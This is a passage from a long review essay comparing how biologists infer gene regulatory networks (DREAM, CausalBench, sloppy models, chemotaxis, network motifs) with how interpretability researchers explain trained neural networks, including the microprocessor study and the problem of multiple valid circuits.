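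*Experimental noise cutoff boosts inferability of transcriptional networks in large-scale gene-deletion studies* shows that perturbing too few genes limits the number of links that any algorithm can infer. *Inferring the role of transcription factors in regulatory networks* treats the links in the *E. coli* network as known and examines whether expression data can determine if each one activates or represses its target. Even with measurements of every gene, the data can settle this for at most 40.8% of the network. A link's effect is easy to determine when the target has one regulator, but when several regulators change together, any of them could be responsible for the target's response.

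### What the measurements leave out

In the example, the biologist could measure every gene that mattered. Suppose instead that an unmeasured protein regulates both B and C, each with strength 0.8. The correlation between B and C is then 0.64, just as it would be if B regulated C directly with strength 0.64. No number of measurements of undisturbed cells would distinguish the two cases, but knocking down B would, because C would respond only if B regulated it.

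Cells contain many such hidden variables, including the unmeasured protein changes that probably hurt the DREAM methods on yeast. Small RNA molecules can also be hidden regulators. *Expression forecasting benchmarks*, by ekernf01, gives the example of a microRNA that targets the genes *FOXA2* and *FAXC*. A model could gain accuracy by linking the two genes, even though the FOXA2 protein does not bind *FAXC*.

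Biologists can sometimes estimate a hidden variable. *Inference of Bacterial Small RNA Regulatory Networks* describes a method that estimates a transcription factor's activity from the expression of its known targets. Because some targets must already be known, the method is easier to use for extending an existing network than for starting a new one.

Averaging hides information too. A microarray usually measures mRNA pooled from a very large number of cells. If A shuts off B, and A is on in half of the cells, the pooled sample has intermediate levels of both genes and doesn't show that the two are never on in the same cell. Sequencing individual cells avoids this, but it misses many mRNA molecules, so it records a zero for some genes that were active. Biologists call these false zeros dropout.

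The number of possible links also makes a network hard to determine. The *E. coli* data in DREAM5 had about 300 transcription factors and 4,297 genes, which allowed some 1.3 million links, and came from 805 microarrays. Because each microarray measures every gene, a method has 805 measurements for choosing among about 300 possible regulators of each gene, but many of those measurements contain much the same information. *On the Choice and Number of Microarrays for Transcriptional Regulatory Network Inference* (Cosgrove, Gardner and Kolaczyk, 2010) reports substantial dependence between the microarrays in an *E. coli* collection, partly because laboratories run them in batches for particular projects.

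Real data sets have all of these problems at once, so a poor score doesn't show which of them caused it. In *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 25 genes and added one problem at a time. The methods used data only from undisturbed cells, usually 800 of them. Under clean conditions, the AUPR was 0.811 for plain correlation, 0.895 for GENIE3, and 0.992 for NOTEARS, which looks for a set of links without feedback loops that best reproduces the data. The scoring ignored the direction of the links. The table gives the change in AUPR from the mildest to the most severe version of each problem.

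| Problem | Where it lies | Correlation | GENIE3 | NOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout of 80% of readings | Data | −0.28 | −0.67 | −0.46 |
| 16 hidden common causes | Data | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| Half the cells have a different network | Data | −0.31 | −0.37 | −0.42 |
| Feedback loops | Network | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| More regulators per gene | Network | −0.41 | −0.34 | −0.05 |

Increasing the number of cells from 200 to 3,200 raised these scores by at most 0.07. Problems in the data worsened NOTEARS's performance far more than problems in the network did, which counts against the third premise. But the simulation favored NOTEARS because it used the type of equation that NOTEARS assumes and its feedback links were much weaker than its other links. A version with nonlinear equations gave similar patterns.

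NOTEARS also got most directions right, which seems to conflict with the three-wiring example. It probably did so because the simulation gave every gene the same amount of noise. Variance then tends to increase from regulator to target, so a gene's variance is a clue to its position in the network. Real genes may not follow this pattern.

### Sloppy models

A biologist who knows the correct wiring still needs numbers to predict what a circuit will do. Suppose a cell makes a gene's mRNA at a constant rate *k* and loses a fraction *d* of it every minute, so the amount settles at *k*/*d*. Measuring that level gives the ratio but not the two rates, since *k* = 10 and *d* = 0.1 produce the same level as *k* = 20 and *d* = 0.2. The ratio is enough to predict that halving production will halve the level, but not how long the fall will take, because that depends on *d*.

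Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism. They found that all 17 were "sloppy", meaning that a model's behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on many others.

To measure this, they defined a quantity *χ*², the average squared change in the model's output when its parameters move away from their published values. The second derivatives of *χ*² with respect to the logarithms of the parameters form a matrix, and each eigenvalue of this matrix gives how steeply *χ*² rises along one combination of parameters. In all but one of the models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. How far parameters can move for a given change in behaviour is inversely proportional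 to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the loosest combination could vary more than 1,000 times as far as the tightest.

One of the models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. An earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points, which left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50. The model still gave narrow predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. Making these predictions by measuring each parameter directly would have been much harder. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that one of them would require measuring 24 parameters to within about 25%. Leaving even one of about 18 of these unmeasured would make the prediction very uncertain.

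More data of the usual kind would not necessarily determine the parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues also considered an ideal case in which the model is exactly right and biologists have 100 measurements per parameter, each with a 10% error. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

Sloppiness depends on the experiments as well as the model, and experiments that isolate each reaction could remove it. But White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that experiments chosen to reveal the parameters can also make the results depend on details the modellers left out, and the model may then stop fitting the data.

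A circuit-level explanation can still hold when its parameter values are poorly constrained, provided the parts and their roles are right. But the wiring can be poorly constrained too. In some kinds of model, setting a parameter to zero deletes a link, so *Identification of neutral biochemical network models from time series data* treats alternative wirings as another form of sloppiness. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that a single pathway in a model, suitably adjusted, might stand in for two parallel pathways in the cell. A correct prediction about one intervention is therefore limited evidence that a model has the right parts.

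Algorithms that try to recover a system's equations as well as its links have succeeded mostly on very small systems. *Data-Driven Discovery of Digital Twins in Biomedical Research* (Métayer, Ballesta and Martinelli, 2025) describes one that recovered 70% of the terms in a three-variable model of the *E. coli* lactose genes, and another that found six of the seven reactions in a simulated signalling chain. The paper attributes these methods' greater success in physics to cleaner data and to systems with few variables, all of them observable.

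### Knocking down hundreds of genes

In DREAM3, a simple formula worked well on simulated cells because every gene had been knocked out separately. Biologists can now run similar experiments on human cells by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one chosen gene in each cell and then sequencing that cell's mRNA.

Chevalley and colleagues built the CausalBench benchmark from two such data sets. One covers K562, a line of leukaemia cells, with knock-downs of 622 genes, and the other covers RPE1, a line of retinal cells, with knock-downs of 383. Each contains about 163,000 cells, of which about 11,000 had no gene knocked down.

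Nobody knows the true network of either cell line, so the main scores come from the knock-downs themselves. If a method predicts that gene A regulates gene B, the benchmark compares B's expression in cells where A is knocked down with its expression in untouched cells, using cells withheld from the method. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the readings in one group would have to shift, on average, to match the other. A high average distance over all predicted links is good. A second score, the false omission rate, is the share of gene pairs with no predicted path from A to B in which knocking down A did change B's expression, so a low rate is good.

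The methods that used the knock-down data did no better than those that used only data from untouched cells. GIES, for example, extends the GES algorithm to use interventions, but it did not beat GES on either cell line. GRNBoost, a faster successor to GENIE3 that ignores which gene was knocked down, was among the best methods overall.

Interventions can narrow the set of wirings that fit the data but never widen it, so the methods were probably at fault. Most of them could not handle hundreds of genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues had to divide the genes into groups and run these methods on each group separately. As a result, any regulators a gene had in other groups became hidden variables.

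The task in a follow-up contest was to make better use of the knock-downs. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports the average Wasserstein distances below for K562 cells, first with a quarter of the interventions and then with all of them.

| Method | 25% of interventions | All interventions |
|---|---|---|
| MeanDifference, top 1,000 links (new) | 0.401 | 0.590 |
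| Guanlab, top 1,000 links (new) | 0.354 | 0.495 |
| Betterboost (new) | 0.345 | 0.447 |
| SparseRC (new) | 0.291 | 0.357 |
| DCDI-G (older) | 0.175 | 0.183 |
| GIES (older) | 0.153 | 0.155 |

The new methods clearly benefited from more interventions, but their scores overstate how good they are. MeanDifference compares B's average expression with and without A knocked down, and ranks links by the size of the difference. This is close to the simple formula from DREAM3. The benchmark gives higher scores for links with large effects, which are the links MeanDifference selects, so it should be expected to score well.

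Neither the method nor the score distinguishes direct from indirect effects, so the cascade error doesn't lower a team's score. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the three leading methods evaluate each pair of genes separately and don't extend well to genes that nobody has knocked down. SparseRC models the network as a whole and performed slightly worse, though it was more competitive with only a quarter of the interventions. The contest showed that knock-downs contain usable information about which genes affect which, but not whether any team had recovered the wiring.

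### Results from 2025 and 2026

The team behind Guanlab has since developed its entry further. *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.5% of the method's 1,000 most confident links in K562 passed a test of whether knocking down the first gene changes the second. Against databases of known interactions, its top 5,000 links had a precision of 67% and a recall of 6%. A list of that length could not have reached a recall above about 10%, because these figures imply about 52,000 known interactions among the genes. Many of those interactions are also physical binding between proteins, which does not mean that one gene regulates the other.

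Some methods can now be applied to large networks. Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, inferred a directed network of 788 genes from knock-downs in K562 cells. But more elaborate methods have not proved reliably better than simple ones. In *geneRNIB*, a 2025 benchmark of ten methods on five data sets, simple models based on correlation often did best. One of its tests measures how well a network helps to predict gene expression, and ekernf01 cautions that a method could score higher on it by including links that are useful for prediction but causally false, like the one between *FOXA2* and *FAXC*.

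*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) is the most informative comparison because it tests the same methods on both simulated and real experiments. It began with simulated networks of 10 genes in which every gene was knocked down. Each inferred network received a score that combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision and a maximum of 1. DCDI, which fits a causal model to all the data together, scored 0.90. AVICI, a neural network trained on other simulated networks, scored 0.92. MeanDifference scored 0.80 and GRNBoost 0.53. Under these conditions, interventions and causal models helped as the theory predicts.

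The advantage disappeared when Sprengel and Velten moved to networks of 40 genes and added realistic measurement noise. DCDI and AVICI got much worse, and MeanDifference performed best, with an AUPR of 0.62. DCDI also failed to finish within two days on networks of more than 50 genes.

Sprengel and Velten then turned to real melanoma cells in which other researchers had used CRISPR to disable genes. They ran the methods that could handle all 221 genes and compared the resulting networks in pairs. In every pair, at most 4.8% of the links found in either network appeared in both. Overlap is bound to be low when one network is much larger than the other, but two networks of similar size that share so few links can't both be mostly right. Sprengel and Velten advise biologists to interpret such networks with caution.

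### What perfect data would leave unsolved

Much of the difficulty is specific to cells, or at least to how biologists can measure them. Dropout, unmeasured proteins, mixed cell types and too few experiments all make inference worse, and none of them is a property of the network's wiring. When simulations remove these problems, several methods recover most of a small network. The benchmarks therefore give little support to the claim that biologists failed because regulatory networks are inherently hard to infer.

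Even perfect measurements of undisturbed cells couldn't distinguish the three wirings. Intervening on the right gene would easily resolve that ambiguity, but redundancy is harder to deal with. An experimenter may have to remove two or more genes together to see what they do, as with the worm's gut genes. The 622 genes in the K562 data form 193,131 pairs and almost 40 million groups of three. Better instruments won't reduce these numbers, but a biologist who already suspects which genes overlap can test far fewer combinations.

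A network may also differ from one cell to another. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* shows that the effects of blocking a signalling protein depend on cell type, so a perfect map of the network in one cell line could mislead someone studying another.

These remaining difficulties give the third premise some support, but the gene-network benchmarks can't show how serious they are, because poor data already limit the results. Even in trained networks, which allow a cleaner test, more than one circuit can account for the same behaviour.

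## What complete access to a trained network changes

The DREAM teams had to infer a wiring diagram from measurements, whereas anyone with a copy of a trained network already has the diagram, because the file contains every weight. The strongest reply to the pessimistic argument is therefore that systems biologists struggled because they could observe and control so little of the cell, while interpretability researchers can observe and control everything in a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on defining faithful explanations of networks, draws the same contrast with weather, brains and economies, on the grounds that researchers can measure and change the smallest variables of a deep learning model "with perfect precision and accuracy".

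Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists. Most of these are also advantages over biologists who study gene networks.

### Olah's list of advantages

A researcher can record without noise how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs, and can repeat the recording on exactly the same neurons. Biologists who sequence single cells miss many of the mRNA molecules, usually measure no proteins, and destroy each cell. Researchers can also inspect every value a trained network computes, so it has none of the hidden variables that misled the gene-network methods.

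A trained network's weights give the sign and strength of every connection. Olah points out that neuroscientists could map every connection in a brain and still not know which ones excite and which inhibit. Biologists have the same difficulty with genes, because expression data often can't show whether a known link activates or represses its target. In a trained network the direction of each connection is also known, so researchers could tell apart the three wirings that produce identical correlations.

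Researchers can also intervene easily on a trained network. Olah cites experiments in which researchers removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and made a game-playing agent unable to see one enemy while leaving its other skills intact. In another experiment, researchers rebuilt a large part of an image classifier from scratch and inserted it into the original. By contrast, the CausalBench experiments reduced the activity of one gene per cell, covered a few hundred genes, and could not set a gene's activity to a chosen value.

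Researchers can also all study the same network. Those who work on the image classifier InceptionV1 know that neuron 447 in layer 4c detects cars, and they can build on thousands of such findings. Biologists share cell lines, but a regulatory network worked out in one line may not hold in another type of cell.

Olah also includes feature visualisation, a technique that starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step to activate a chosen neuron more strongly. If the result is only an ear, the neuron probably detects ears and not whole dogs. Biologists can't search through possible conditions this way, and the DREAM5 data didn't cover growth on rhamnose, the one sugar that would have revealed what RhaR does. But this advantage is less secure than the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that feature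 visualisations can look convincing while having little to do with the computation they are supposed to explain.

Another advantage on the list, weight-tying, applies mainly to image classifiers. These networks use the same detector at every position in an image, so a researcher needs to study it only once. Olah estimates that the early visual layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. Transformers reuse their weights at every token position, but a large language model still has far too many distinct neurons to study them all by hand.

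Together, these advantages remove most problems caused by poor data. Researchers still have to deal with redundancy, decide which experiments to run, and work out how to interpret the results.

### A processor with every transistor in view

A neuroscience paper had already tested whether such access is enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) adapted Lazebnik's radio example, replacing the radio with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games, and it gave the state of every transistor at every moment.

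Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using small stores called registers and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of the MOS 6502 chip. Their simulator was too slow to play the games, so they studied only the first ten seconds of each. They then disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling a transistor had no effect on any game in 1,565 cases and stopped all three in 1,560. Another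 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for just one.

A neuroscientist might conclude that some of those 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. Suppose one transistor helps with a certain kind of subtraction and, of the games tested, only Donkey Kong does that subtraction before its first frame. Disabling the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong in the test, but it would also stop any other game that needed the same subtraction.

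People who study language models can make a similar mistake. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits for several tasks in five models. Disabling the large components in a task's circuit reduced accuracy more than disabling a random set of the same size. But the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so a block could be necessary for a task without being specialised for it. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied between examples of the same task.

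The other methods that Jonas and Kording tried also gave results that resembled findings about brains:

- An algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type.
- Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five examples that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting that brightness.
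- Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
- A method that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but neither explains how the chip processes information.

Another analysis, close to network inference, tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict later activity in another, a relationship called Granger causality. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. The gene-network methods made the same kind of errors, but noise and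 missing measurements can't explain the errors on the chip.

### Objections to the processor study

Jonas and Kording had nearly every advantage on Olah's list, so their result shows that access alone does not produce understanding. Neuroscientists disagree about how much more it shows. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some said they had long had the same idea and others called it an attack on a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

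The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected to comparing a processor with a brain, telling Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading", since brains evolved, contain a great deal of redundancy and rewire themselves as they learn. He also noted that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, which isn't true of a brain. The rules of Donkey Kong, for example, are in the game's program, so no study of the transistors alone could have recovered them. A trained network has fixed weights and gives repeatable results, as a processor does, but what it has learned is in the weights.

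*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* develops this objection. Engineers make the levels of a computer independent, so that a chip designer doesn't need to know anything about games, and there is little reason to expect one transistor's activity to match anything on the screen. Training, by contrast, adjusts all of a network's weights together to improve its final output, which may tie its internal parts more closely to the things it processes. The essay's evidence is that researchers using methods much like those of neuroscience have found many interpretable units in trained networks and can steer the networks by changing those units. This is a good reason to expect better results than Jonas and Kording got. But a unit can appear interpretable without doing what it appears to do, as the transistors that tracked brightness show.

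Others blame the choice of experiments, and Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that disabling transistors would have been much more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes varying the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour is clear, then doing the same with small groups to discover the logic gates, then with adders and larger units. Benster thinks this could produce a description that would satisfy an electrical engineer. But the method depends on finding the right groups at each stage, and Benster doubts that anyone knows what the groups are in a brain.

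It also helps to have a good guess about what a circuit does. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* answers Jonas and Kording with the example of a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly's head is pointing. The author worked out the effective wiring, then used a computer to search for connection strengths that would make the circuit work as a ring attractor, a loop of neurons in which a peak of activity moves around as the head turns. This explains how such a circuit could work, but the fly's actual connection strengths may differ from those the search found.

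### Disabling parts in combination

Artificial neural networks are closer to brains than processors are. Lindsay (2022) argued in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists should use these networks to check their methods. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) did so in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, using a very small network that plays Space Invaders. They evolved it with an algorithm that alters the wiring as well as the weights. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human player.

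Disabling the network's parts one at a time gave contradictory results. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single change.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then disabled many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it joins a group of working parts, taken over all the orders in which the parts could join. Suppose a network scores 100 if either A or B is working and 0 if neither is. Disabling either one alone doesn't change the score, so testing them separately suggests that neither matters. In the Shapley calculation, whichever part joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 50. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network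 they tested.

Complete access makes such experiments possible, but a network with *N* parts has 2^*N* combinations of parts, and Fakhar and Hilgetag could test only a sample even in their tiny network. A Shapley value also measures how much a part contributes without showing what it does. To learn what the parts did, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to study the network's connections. They traced the most critical contributions to two neurons that inhibited themselves and each other.

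### One network, many explanations

Identifiability was a problem for gene networks because different wirings fitted the same data. In a trained network the wiring is known, but the same problem arises in explaining the network's behaviour, because several circuits or algorithms may fit it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to let them check a very large number of possible explanations. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler gates in more than one way. A network could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and output 1 if both conditions hold, or it could compute "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds.

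The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

Knowing a neuron's activations exactly may not determine which logic gate it implements. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts anything above 0.3 as "on", but an AND gate if the cutoff is 0.7. Later neurons rule out some combinations of these descriptions, but many remain.

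Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. They tested each match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to the network. Intervening on the right gene was enough to distinguish the three gene wirings, but here many explanations remained even with perfect interventions.

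As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Some of these explanations differ only trivially, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though there was no clear further reduction after four gates. Language models are much larger, which might increase the number of explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which might reduce it.

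### Competing circuits in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found the same problem in real language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and compared it to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different parts perform the same function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found it, by testing every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

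*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. As a simplified example, suppose four components add 5, 3, 6 and 2 points to the score for the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the score is above 7. The first two components total 8, and so do the last two, so either pair is enough. A researcher who found either pair could call it the circuit for the task, although the full model uses all four. A large model has an enormous number of possible combinations, so many will have nearly the same total.

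If this argument is right, confident answers should have more alternative circuits, because they leave more room above the threshold. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found the reverse. The disagreement may arise because one concerns groups of neurons that can produce an answer by themselves, and the other concerns groups whose removal changes the answer.

Sometimes the explanations differ because the task is really several tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different versions of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on one another's examples. A set of arithmetic questions, for instance, might include some that a model answers from memory and others that it works out. The paper proposes grouping the examples by how the model processes them, then finding a circuit for each group.

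### Comparing explanations without stating them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) suggest getting around the problem by asking whether two models work the same way without first specifying how either works. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

To test this, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its method unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal activity is closer to that of its own variants than to that of the other model. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer, in which case the two models probably use different methods, and 1 if the other model is just as likely to be closer.

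Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sorted the list and two that looked for duplicates by counting, and made 100 models of each. Pairs of models with the same solution had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions.

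They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works the same way.

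But researchers must choose a circuit before they can use the method, because it makes variants by changing everything outside that circuit. If several circuits fit the behaviour, the score may depend on which one they chose.

### From an intervention to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose a general procedure for getting from experimental results to a claim about how a network works. The Dallas prompt, where the model reached "Austin" partly through features for Texas, can illustrate it. Researchers should treat their choice of unit, here the feature, as a hypothesis, and check whether neurons or larger groups explain the answer better. They should show that the model uses the information about Texas, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. They should then establish what the Texas features do, how they depend on other parts, and whether the account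 holds under other conditions or in other models. If it doesn't, they may have chosen the wrong unit. At every stage, they should ask how much the result depends on how they measured it.

Suppressing a feature and seeing the answer change shows that the feature matters but not what it does. Replacing the Texas features with California features and getting "Sacramento" is a better test of what the features do, because their proposed role predicts that particular answer.

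Hu and colleagues cite research on zebra finches as a warning. Temporarily silencing one brain area stops a finch singing at once, but a finch with permanent damage to the same area soon recovers. The sudden change apparently disrupts other areas that could function without the silenced one, which makes that area look more important than it is. Ablating an attention head in a language model can have the opposite effect, because later components partly compensate and the head looks less important than it was.

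A study of mice shows how a few well-chosen interventions can reveal redundancy. While a mouse waits to make a movement, areas on both sides of its brain hold a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. The pattern soon returned when researchers briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the waiting period ended. They concluded that either side can maintain the pattern and restore it in the other. They didn't need to test every combination of neurons because they were choosing between specific hypotheses.

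Hu and colleagues offer principles and examples, but no experiment showing that their procedure leads to a single explanation. The XOR network suggests that it sometimes won't, since both algorithms there passed every intervention on their intermediate steps.

### When more than one explanation is a problem

Having several explanations is harmless if they agree about everything a researcher wants to know. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two different ways that always give the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict the output of the XOR network could use any of the 85 circuits, because each one is right on all four possible inputs.

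Nobody can check a language model on every possible input. Two circuits that agree on a few hundred test sentences might disagree on an unusual one, and then it matters which one describes what the model does. The choice also matters when trying to remove a behaviour. In the example with four components, deleting the first two would not change the model's answer, because the other two would still contribute a total of 8.

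*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the use of circuits as evidence about a model, as a safety review might require. It found that reasonable differences in the analysis led to different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. A reviewer who saw only one of them could be misled about how the model works, even if the analyst had made no mistake.

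## Gene circuits that biologists have explained

Biologists have not reliably mapped the regulatory network of a whole cell, but they have worked out some of its circuits in detail. These circuits are the main evidence for the optimistic argument, because biologists could understand them even though nobody designed them to be understood. They support it more strongly if they are typical, and if whatever makes them simple also affects trained networks.

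### When a circuit counts as explained

A circuit-level explanation has to name the parts behind a behaviour, give the role of each, and correctly predict what happens when one of them changes. Matthiessen, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, describes how biologists arrive at one. They first specify the behaviour, then propose a set of parts and connections, drawing on their data and on similar systems they already understand. Several proposals may remain at this stage, and each is only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how the behaviour could arise. Biologists then use interventions to narrow them down, because changing one part should affect the parts that a correct model places downstream of it.

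The procedure works best when each part does the same job whatever the rest of the system is doing. In *Network Analyses in Systems Biology*, Green, Şerban and colleagues describe a protein, JNK, whose job varies. JNK takes part in the signalling that controls whether a cell kills itself, the process Lazebnik studied. One study found that JNK promotes cell death, another that it prevents cell death, and a third that it has no effect. Other researchers then exposed colon cancer cells to various combinations of signalling molecules and found that a rise in JNK went with more cell death, less, or no change, depending on the combination. Describing JNK's role therefore requires describing the state of the network around it.

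Some philosophers conclude that mechanistic explanation fails for large cellular networks. They argue that the behaviour belongs to the network as a whole, so it can't be divided among the parts, and that most facts about the parts make no difference to it. Matthiessen replies that mechanistic explanations have never had to describe every part. A physiologist can explain how the heart pumps blood without mentioning individual cells, and an explanation of how the parts affect one another is still mechanistic.

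Green and colleagues, among them the philosopher Ingo Brigandt, see network analysis partly as an extension of the search for mechanisms and partly as something new. For example, a network in which most parts have few links and a few have very many will usually survive the loss of a random part because of its overall pattern of links, whatever the individual parts do.

### How a bacterium adapts

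*E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When the concentration of food rises, the bacterium tumbles less and keeps going the same way. If the concentration then stays high, the tumbling rate returns almost exactly to its old value, so the bacterium can detect the next change.

Biologists know which proteins control when the bacterium tumbles. An enzyme called CheA activates a protein that makes it tumble, and CheA becomes less active when food molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface. Two other proteins then reset CheA's activity. CheR raises it by attaching chemical tags to the receptors, and CheB lowers it by removing them.

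In 1997 Barkai and Leibler proposed a model of this resetting. In simplified form, let *A* be the activity of the receptors and *M* the number of tags. CheR adds tags at a constant rate *r*, and CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *bA*:

d*M*/d*t* = *r* − *bA*

The number of tags stops changing only when *A* = *r*/*b*. The amount of food does not appear in this expression, so the activity returns to the same value however much food there is. Engineers call this integral feedback. The model also predicts that more CheB would raise *b* and so change the resting activity, but that the bacterium would still return to this new level after each change in food. When experimenters altered the amounts of several of the proteins, the tumbling rate and the time to adapt changed, but adaptation stayed precise.

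Later researchers argued that any system that adapts this precisely must contain integral feedback. The philosopher Pierre-Alain Braillard considers their result a different kind of explanation, in which a design principle explains the circuit's structure and the molecules hardly matter. Matthiessen objects that some thermostats also use integral feedback, so the principle alone can't distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat. This objection seems right for anyone who wants to intervene. A biologist can use the principle to decide what kind of circuit to look for, but needs experiments on the proteins to learn that CheB is the part to change.

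### Patterns that recur

Uri Alon, whose textbook changed Wentworth's mind, looked for simplicity in a larger network, a map of known regulation in *E. coli* with 424 nodes and 519 links. He searched it for motifs, which are small wiring patterns that are unusually common.

The simplest motif is a gene that regulates itself. If the 519 links pointed to nodes at random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of pointing back to the node it started from, so we would expect about 519/424, or 1.2, to do so. In the real network, 40 do. Another motif is the feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Y, and both X and Y regulate Z. *Book Review* gives Alon's count as 42, compared with about 1.7 in a random network.

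The size of this excess depends on the random networks used for comparison. A few transcription factors regulate many genes, so their targets often overlap by chance. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter of an online course on biological circuits, describes a stricter comparison that allows for this. The method cuts every link in half and joins the loose ends at random, so each gene keeps its original number of incoming and outgoing links. The table gives the expected counts, with their standard deviations, under both methods.

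| Pattern | Random network | Expected | Found | Standard deviations above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Links placed freely | 1.2 ± 1.1 | 40 | 35 |
| Feed-forward loop | Links placed freely | 1.7 ± 1.3 | 42 | 31 |
| Feed-forward loop | Each gene keeps its link counts | 7 ± 5 | 42 | 7 |

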